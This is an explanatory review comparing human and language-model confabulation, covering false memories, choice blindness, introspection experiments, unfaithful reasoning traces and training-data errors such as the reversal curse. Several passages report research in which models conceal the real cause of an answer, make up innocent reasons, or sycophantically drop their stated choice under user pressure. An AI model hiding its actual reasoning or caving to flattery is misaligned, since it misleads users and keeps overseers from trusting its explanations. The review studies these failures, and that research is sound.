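### With the list in view

*The Price of Meaning* also helps to explain the conflicting results by comparing several systems on the same 24 lists. The embedding system again accepted 14 of the missing words. A memory that links words into a graph according to their embeddings accepted five. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with the list in its prompt, accepted none. Keyword search also accepted none, but it agreed with the embedding system on only 15.5% of ordinary queries because it matches words rather than meanings.

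The embedding system compares words only by meaning, and by that measure "sleep" belongs on the list. A language model has the list itself in its context, the text it is working from, and can search it for the exact word. Barman and colleagues report that inside Qwen, too, the missing words were indistinguishable from the studied ones, yet the model answered correctly. They argue that people do worse because they have no such record to consult and must check their memory of a word with the same system that made it seem familiar. This is plausible, but the experiments included no people, and the researchers declare a financial interest in a company, Dynamis Labs.

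The larger models had the lists in their prompts, so their scores measure reading more than remembering. A person who took the test with the lists on the desk would probably also score close to 100%. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models with people on memory is inherently flawed. When a model invents a birthday, it draws on its parameters, not on a list in the prompt. It would be fairer to train a model on the lists and then ask about them without including them in the prompt.

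Models can falsely recognise things even when the material is in view. Cao and colleagues gave 980 pairs of made-up object and location names to GPT-4.1, then asked it about these pairs and 980 new ones that recombined the same names. The model recognised nearly all the studied pairs, but it also accepted 16.9% of the new pairs when each name had only one partner and 52.5% when each had 20. This is closer to a human false memory than anything in the word-list results, because familiar parts make a new combination seem familiar. The length of the conversation had a similar effect. All the questions for a set of pairs were asked in one conversation, and false acceptances rose from 12.7% near its start to 64.9% near its end.

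Some evidence suggests that facts stored in a model's parameters also interfere with one another. *The Price of Meaning* reports that Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered every question on topics with fewer than 50 close neighbours in Wikipedia, but only 11% of those on topics with more than 1,000. However, the researchers grouped the questions only by how crowded their topics were. Questions on crowded topics may also concern facts that the training text rarely states, which alone would make errors more likely.

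### Direct comparisons

None of these studies tested people and models side by side. In a 2025 abstract, *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs*, Šardi and Repovš propose such a comparison but report no results. They would give people ambiguous or misleading cues to long-term memories and measure their accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, then give models parallel tasks. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague.

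In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, a related student project in Ljubljana, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar judged 608 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and classed 59% as confabulations. They designed the prompts to elicit confabulation, for example by including a false premise, so 59% isn't a typical rate. They also had no human comparison group.

*The Character of Confabulation*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies Kopelman's two types to a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It replaces clinical judgement with three measurements: how sharply the model's probabilities favour the tokens it writes, how much it elaborates, and the gap between its reported and actual confidence. When the model answered trivia questions without reasoning first, it declined to answer 69% of the time and was right 3% of the time. With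 reasoning, it was right 17% of the time but confabulated 66% of the time. The paper classes 29% of all answers given with reasoning as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked.

The clinical labels don't fit well. Kopelman distinguishes spontaneous confabulations, which nobody asked for, from provoked ones. Every answer in this experiment was a reply to a question, so all the false answers were provoked. The measurements instead separate elaborate false answers from brief ones.

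Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that invented answers reflect a human-like urge to make sense of things through stories. They used a text classifier to score how story-like answers were, from 0 to 1, in three existing collections of dialogue. Invented answers scored higher in all three. But the widest gap, 0.620 for invented answers against 0.518 for the others, was in a collection where people had written the answers. Where ChatGPT had written the invented answers, the gap was only 0.655 against 0.638. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that people embellish than that models do.

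Kim and colleagues look instead at whether a model could have answered correctly. They take the term "semantic illusion" from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. To find similar lapses in models, they asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in about ten wordings, with varied instructions and decoding settings. Of the errors the models first made, 62% were semantic illusions, meaning that the model answered at least one version of the question correctly. Another 36% were confabulations, where the model answered no version correctly, and in the remaining 2% it expressed uncertainty.

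The parallel with the Moses question is loose, because people who answer "two" know about Noah far more securely than the models know the right answers. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the wordings and Llama on 13%, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

When the researchers added a version that invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share expressing uncertainty rose to 32%. Admitting uncertainty in any one version was enough to earn the uncertain label, so the models had not become reliably candid. Even so, most of their apparent confabulations were unlike those of Henry, who believed what he said about his marriage. In this respect the models look more like the exam student who bluffs until the instructions give a reason to stop.

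### Does the likeness matter?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that people confabulate too, so we can learn about models from the likeness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answers this kind of argument in *Humans versus Machines*, without naming Hinton. He writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, don't think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders, whereas models have no intentions or emotions. Models make errors because they reconstruct which words are statistically likely, a process that produces both true and false statements and would produce some false ones even with perfect data.

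Marcus's point that truths and falsehoods come from the same process doesn't distinguish models from people. Dean's accurate and inaccurate memories presumably came from one process too, and he couldn't tell them apart. Marcus also claims that models never check what they say, but some now do. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" before counting its Ds, and a model with web search can compare an answer with a source. These checks are often unreliable, as Dean's was.

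His claim about causes is better supported. De Boer and colleagues find many parallels between patients and models, but mainly in behaviour, since both fill gaps and produce a coherent story. They attribute human confabulation to a breakdown in judging the source or time of a memory, or in checking it, within a conscious mind that has memories of its own past. A model has no such past, so its invented facts can't be failed memories of it. They regard a model that repeats an error from its training text as misinformed rather than confabulating. Even their closest parallels are loose. They compare a model's temperature setting with dopamine, which affects how well the brain separates signals from noise, but point out that temperature is one number, while dopamine acts through several kinds of receptor in different brain regions.

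The best candidate for a shared cause is interference among things with similar meanings. *The Geometry of Forgetting* claims that its results "are not an analogy", because brains and embeddings are subject to the same geometry. Its own simulations of forgetting give a reason to doubt this. Competing memories caused noticeable forgetting when the embeddings had 64 dimensions, but almost none at 128 and even less at 256. The estimates it cites for the brain range from 100 to 500 dimensions, and they come from recordings of the visual cortex, not from areas that specialise in memory. This objection doesn't apply to the word-list result, which doesn't need competing memories. But that result shows only that similarity of meaning is enough to produce the error in a machine, not that people make the error for that reason.

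Whatever the cause turns out to be, Marcus is right that human errors don't excuse a model's. We wouldn't accept a calculator that gets sums wrong just because people do too. Marcus points out that the goal is to build machines that reason reliably, not to recreate people, with their lies and disorders.

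## Do people and models know why they gave an answer?

People confabulate about their own reasons as well as about their past. Psychologists have shown this by secretly controlling the cause of an action, so they know when the person's explanation is wrong. Researchers have recently run similar experiments on models. They can also change a model's internal activity and see whether how it describes itself changes too.

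### Made-up reasons

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., who had undergone this operation. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

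When the researchers asked P.S. why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw goes with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, could see the shovel but had not seen the snow. He could have said that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that comes up with a story to explain whatever the person does.

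In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people with intact brains do much the same. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson also noted that people who only heard an experiment described often gave the same explanations as participants. Participants may therefore have been applying common beliefs about why people like things rather than observing their own minds.

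Critics question Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion more than their results. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggest that the shoppers compared the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the best so far. Position would then affect the choice only by setting the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said the last pair seemed better would be correctly reporting the comparison that decided the choice. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that many of the causes Nisbett and Wilson asked about showed up only as differences between groups, which no single participant could have seen.

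In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that timing also matters, because people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a problem but do worse when someone asks them for reasons afterwards. Together, these objections limit the claim to some causes and some ways of asking. P.S.'s explanation is still wrong, because a chicken shed had nothing to do with why his left hand picked the shovel.

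### Defending the wrong choice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect when healthy people give reasons that could not be true (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give each person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

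Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they later said they had suspected. Some justified their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. Participants explained swapped choices with about as much detail and confidence as real ones.

This result shows that people can invent a reason on the spot without realising it. It is weaker evidence that they never knew their real reason. They may have had one and then forgotten which face it applied to, especially as the faces were similar and the choice had no consequences. People detect more swaps when they care about the subject. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites detection rates of 33% to 50% for moral attitudes, as well as measurements of pupil size which suggest that some participants register a swap without mentioning it.

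Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that the way of asking makes a large difference (*A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*). They repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Evidently they still remembered much of what they needed, but simply asking them "why?" had failed to bring it out.

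### One experiment on people and models

Wu tested choice blindness in people and language models. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and selected the better one in each pair. Developers often collect preferences for post-training this way. For four of the pairs, Wu showed participants the rejected reply on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice.

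Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose a reply that explained Lucifer's association with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% measures how often people failed to object, and many of them hadn't lost track of their choice. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification matched the reply the person had originally selected. It clearly drew on the swapped reply in only 21%, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Many preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. Language models did the initial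 coding of the justifications, though Wu reports that people checked which reply each one matched.

Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to each of 15 models. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, the experimenter calmly praised it for preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account of their choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

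These models had an advantage over the people, because their first answer was still in the conversation. To see how much this mattered, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that was only a label, such as "B", without reasons. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7% of trials. Six models rejected nearly all false attributions in both versions, and acceptance fell in one.

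If DeepSeek-R1 had relied on a lasting record of its preference, removing its written reasons should have made little difference. The large rise suggests that it was comparing the experimenter's claim with its own text. A paragraph criticising reply A contradicts the claim that the model preferred A, and that is harder to overlook than a single letter. The six models that did not need the reasons may have used the letter, or may have compared the two replies again and chosen the same one.

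The design can't separate these possibilities. A model that gives no reasons before its second turn has less text to re-read, but it may also have a weaker preference to begin with. Wu found that models accepted false attributions more often when their first choice disagreed with the human label, and treats that disagreement as a sign of a weak preference. Since the label was still there, a model that accepted the claim may have noticed the error and gone along with the user. When the experimenter instead pressed 13 of the models to reconsider, the median model sycophantically gave up its choice in 91.4% of trials.

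The people were shown a different text as their choice and could not see the original, whereas the models were given a false statement about a choice they could look up. The results therefore do not show that models know their own choices better than people do.

Wu worries about how unstable preferences affect post-training. In a third experiment, swapping 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, which scores replies during post-training, lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers could easily miss such an error. But we can't infer from the 91% how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary work nobody swaps the replies, and the software records the original click.

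### What a model carries forward

A person who secretly picks a number holds it in mind until someone asks for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether models do this by telling them to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When the experimenters later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten.

The model had not stored a choice. Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so the number came only from the random draw during sampling. The model then gave an explanation that fit whichever number had come up. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the model's context, it gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. When they also supplied a reason, it gave that reason. So models can keep a secret choice and report a reason for it, but an instruction to choose does not by itself create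 the choice or the reason.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested how 19 open models respond when their earlier text is altered partway through an answer. Whenever a model produced the word "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each model answered 100 simple questions with 101 different replacements.

Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been switched. Between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place, usually attributing it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. After Qwen2.5-72B correctly gave the number of days in a week, the software inserted "rowboat", and the model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word, though 12% to 48% still contained the correct answer.

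The swaps nevertheless affected the predictions of all 19 models. Cetoli measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Over the eight tokens after a swap, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an unaltered answer, so the typical token's probability was about 6% to 42% lower. A model need not monitor its own behaviour for this to happen, because an odd word makes any text harder to predict, whoever wrote it.

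The test also made the right explanation hard to find and express. The models weren't told that anyone might tamper with their output, and a typo is normally a much more likely cause than tampering. If a model had tried to explain that "the" was missing, that word would have been replaced too. Cetoli used only open models small enough for one graphics card, and other language models judged the replies. The results are good evidence that models invent innocent causes for their own odd output, but they don't show that a model couldn't detect tampering if told to look for it.

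### Stated reasoning and actual causes

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to familiar names, also examined how it adds two numbers. Given 36 + 59, Haiku used two sets of features at once. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

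Haiku learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and it learned to describe addition from people's descriptions. Nothing in training required its description to match its method. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's account, the shoppers explained their choices using common knowledge about choices. Haiku's description would be just as good if someone else had done the sum.

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out steps before it answers. It computes the answer partly from these steps, so they can influence it, but they may leave out other influences. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

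*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. Three grading methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword count also found that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. The shorter length of final answers could also explain some of the gap. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

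In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought into each model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious item. Einstein and the other expected items normally appeared more than 99% of the time. With the inserted thought, they appeared between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason given.

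The researchers then asked why the item was missing. When the inserted thought gave hatred of humans as the reason, the models disclosed it in 1% to 18% of their replies. When it gave a milder reason, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientists, they disclosed it in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they made up acceptable reasons, such as wanting a more diverse list. The disclosure rates are probably too low, because the researchers appear to have asked after every run, including those where the item was still on the list.

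At least one model referred to the inserted thought as part of its private reasoning, so it evidently had access to that thought, whereas P.S.'s left hemisphere had never seen the snow. A model that has the cause in its context but gives another reason may be leaving the cause out because post-training discouraged hostile statements. The higher disclosure rates for milder reasons fit this explanation. Hao and colleagues also found increased activity associated with deception and sycophancy while the models invented their reasons, though this doesn't establish that the models intended to deceive.

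Even when a stated reason did guide a choice, it can be wrong about why the choice worked. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a model adjust the settings used to compile computer programs. Its changes improved performance 72% of the time, but its predictions about the cause matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case it tried to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In a second task, tuning the training of a neural network, 90% of the explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of the changes helped. The study covers only two tasks, but it illustrates that a good result doesn't confirm the explanation given for it.

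### Looking for introspection

Models could still have some access to their own internal states. To test this, an experimenter has to know what is in a model's state without relying on what the model says. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first released in 2025, that do this by planting a concept in that state.

For the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. This leaves a list of numbers, v, that represents bread. While the model answers a question, the experimenter adds it to the activity h at one layer of the network:

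h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The model is told that someone may inject a "thought", and the experimenter asks whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own reply.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. But Lindsey warns that the model may have invented the details it added, such as how the thought felt.

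Another experiment closely resembles choice blindness. Lindsey made the model answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. Normally it said the word was an accident. But if he had planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before the forced answer, it more often claimed the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model was therefore using its earlier internal states as well as the visible text to judge whether the word was its own, even though the explanation it gave was false.

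Later experiments on open models reproduced the detection but cast doubt on what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's theory, in that the model registers that something is unusual and then makes up what it was. But some reports may reflect confusion. At one setting that produced frequent detections, Qwen also claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands.

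Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that in Lindsey's test, "someone changed my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activity directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, but their result shows that a model could pass his test just by detecting unusual activity, without representing its own states as such.

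*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found something like such an alarm in Gemma 3 27B. Features that respond to injected activity suppress others that support a default answer of "no", much as familiar names suppress Haiku's default refusal. The ability came from post-training. Before it, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The finished model reported 10.8% of injections at one setting. When the researchers disabled the internal direction associated with refusing requests, this rose to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. So models may detect more than they report. How they report it also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, but a similar document helped a Qwen model.

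The case for a limited ability to notice unusual internal states is therefore fairly strong, but the case for richer self-knowledge is weak. Noticing such a state is also much simpler than identifying which of many influences led to an answer.

### What to expect from "explain your answer"

People explain an answer by combining what they remember with general beliefs about why people do things. They usually can't tell the two apart, but they remember more if someone asks soon and goes through the decision step by step. A model's explanation is another answer, computed from the conversation and the internal states that the conversation produced. Reasons the model wrote before answering may have shaped the answer, but those it gives only afterwards may describe how people would normally reach such an answer, as Haiku's account of addition did.

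An explanation of either kind can still be useful for checking the answer. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, even though Haiku didn't add the numbers that way. A better way to find out what caused an answer is to change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position by comparing many shoppers' choices, without relying on anyone's explanation. This is easier with a model, because researchers can remove a hint and run the same question again without the first attempt affecting the second.

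## How do patterns in the training data become systematic errors?

Researchers can test how training data causes errors by deleting documents, or by training a model on invented facts in chosen proportions, and seeing which errors follow. When a fact is missing from the data, the model's guesses vary, as with Kalai's birthday, but a pattern in the data can bias every answer in the same direction. The model may then choose a common answer over a correct rare one, ignore half of a question, fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B", repeat a popular myth or fall back on a stereotype.

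### Rare facts and likely answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in a model's training data mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they looked for documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

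To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents, but changed little on those with few, because the model already got most of them wrong. This is good evidence that the number of matching documents affects accuracy, although the count was crude. Only a third of the matching documents that the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

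They estimated from the trend in model size that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts without looking anything up. Adding another large dataset would probably not help much, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Giving the model a relevant document was more promising. Newer models still have this problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that larger models do better on average but persistently fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-sensitive facts.

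How common a piece of text is can affect a model's accuracy even when the model could work out the answer from the question alone. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words, although the rule was the same. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test, so trouble with spelling doesn't explain the gap.

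McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. One of the test sentences was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." GPT-4 decoded the name as "Annabeth" and "Copyright" as "Prophetic".

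Suppose a model is deciphering a coded name, and the correct answer is "Annathon". Before the model takes the coded letters into account, "Annabeth" is 100 times likelier. If the letters favour "Annathon" by 20 to 1, the odds are still 100/20, or 5 to 1, in favour of "Annabeth". Greedy decoding would make a consistent error, giving the wrong name every time, while sampling would give the right one about one time in six.

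If the model applied the cipher perfectly, the letters would rule out "Annabeth" and the name's popularity would make no difference. The error therefore requires both a strong prior preference and imperfect use of the evidence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's answers look as though it calculates these two terms separately, not that it does.

Common tasks have a similar advantage over rare ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

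In the follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks at first, but better on the common ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. This fits the Bayesian account, because working step by step gives the model better evidence without removing its preference for likely text.

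*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) restates the argument using GPT-4's cipher scores, which don't measure how large the effect is in current models. The effect should be small when a model can write and run a short program to shift the letters, since the program works equally well on common and rare sentences.

### When one association hides another

A model can also know a correct answer and still miss it because another association is stronger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Olmo-7B, an open model whose training data are public, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Fei-Fei Li, who fits, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They call this knowledge overshadowing. One part of the question dominates, and the model answers almost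 as if the other part weren't there:

P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A)

Here A is "AI scientist" and B is "female".

To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned five open models, which means that they trained them further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained invented facts, such as where made-up events took place, and one kind of fact outnumbered another by between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. The researchers then asked about the less common kind and counted how often the model gave the answer that belonged to the common kind. They divided this by how often the model gave that answer when it was correct. For Llama-2-7B and the locations of events, the results were:

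| Common facts for each rare one | Relative error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% |
| 25 | 59.4% |
| 50 | 67.8% |
| 100 | 74.4% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe this kind of rise with a formula:

R = α log(P/P₀)

where R is the relative error rate, P is the ratio of common to rare facts, and α and P₀ are constants that depend on the setting. Each tenfold increase in the ratio should then add the same number of percentage points. In the table a tenfold increase adds 23.2 points, so the formula predicts about 60.4% at 25 to 1 and 67.4% at 50 to 1, close to what the researchers measured. The rise can't continue at this rate for long, because another two tenfold increases would take the error rate above 100%.

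They fitted the formula to models trained from scratch on artificial strings of tokens, then used it to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the measured rate. The 2024 experiments only weakly support their claim that larger models overshadow more. In the Pythia family, the average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, which has about 17 times as many parameters. The rate hardly changed across the three sizes in between.

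Overshadowing differs from ignorance because the model may still have the right answer. The 2025 paper tests this by removing the overshadowed word from a question and running the model on both versions. If "African" has little influence on the model's answer to "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", the probabilities stay almost the same without it. The method then subtracts the log-probabilities for the shortened question from those for the full one, which favours answers that depend on "African". On one set of overshadowed facts, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method doesn't teach the model anything new, so the model must already have held information about many of the answers it had missed.

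They also found examples in more capable models. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it. When a longer prompt described the rest of the thought experiment, with the cat still dead at the start, the model gave 50%. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly named Kaplan, who wrote a well-known paper on scaling laws, as an author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title. These single examples don't show how often such models make this kind of mistake. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces the cause to competing pathways through attention heads, the network components that pass information from one token to another.

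### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which a text states a fact also affects what a model learns. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", each phrased in 30 ways but always with the description before the name. The model then produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from a name 0.1% of the time.

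Other facts in the experiment had the name first. When the researchers gave the model the description from one of these facts, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model hadn't even partly learned the reverse. It could, however, easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, so that it can predict B. That step doesn't require the model to predict A from B.

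GPT-4 showed a milder version of this failure with real people. With ten attempts at each question, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked about her. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data. They suspect that the celebrity's name comes before the parent's more often than after it in that data.

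In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, so more text alone doesn't solve it. They attribute it to the uneven distribution of language, in which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. A fact that appears only a few times may never appear in both orders. Training on reversed copies of the text, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

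The reversal curse also depends on the type of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained with a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A system that learns from text therefore doesn't necessarily have the curse.

Researchers were still working on the cause of the reversal curse in 2025 and 2026. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that a model represents a person one way as the subject of a sentence and another way as the thing it has to predict, and that it also mixes up its representations of different people. The paper's solutions work well on reversal tasks but rely on a design made specifically for those tasks.

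Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler partial remedy in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with one billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when trained only on the original facts.

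They also prove why this can work in a very simple network. After training only on husbands, the network gives every candidate wife the same score. The added statements force it to link each name with itself, and the simplest way to fit both kinds of statement also gives the correct wife a higher score. But the proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which a real model would have to learn elsewhere.

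People find some sequences, such as the alphabet or a list of numbers, harder to recall backwards. This is only weakly similar to the reversal curse, because a person reciting a sequence backwards has to reconstruct its order, while the model fails to connect two items at all. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually also say who the first woman in space was, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment. Knowing about the curse lets us predict where a model will fail, but not what it will say. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might abstain or name a different man each time.

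### Falsehoods in the training text

Some errors are already in the training data. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans released *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that people with common misconceptions would answer wrongly. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. There is no good evidence that this causes arthritis, though many people believe it does. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

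Larger models generally did worse on these questions, probably because a model that is better at predicting text is also better at reproducing the myths in it. They did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, which suggests that the misconceptions were the problem. The 58% is not a typical accuracy rate, because the researchers chose many of the questions after finding that GPT-3 got them wrong. The test is now mainly of historical interest because its questions and answers have been public for years, so a recent model may have learned them directly.

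In a more recent case, from 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called "bixonimania", in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and dark skin around them. They introduced it in a blog post and then in two papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers post work before peer review.

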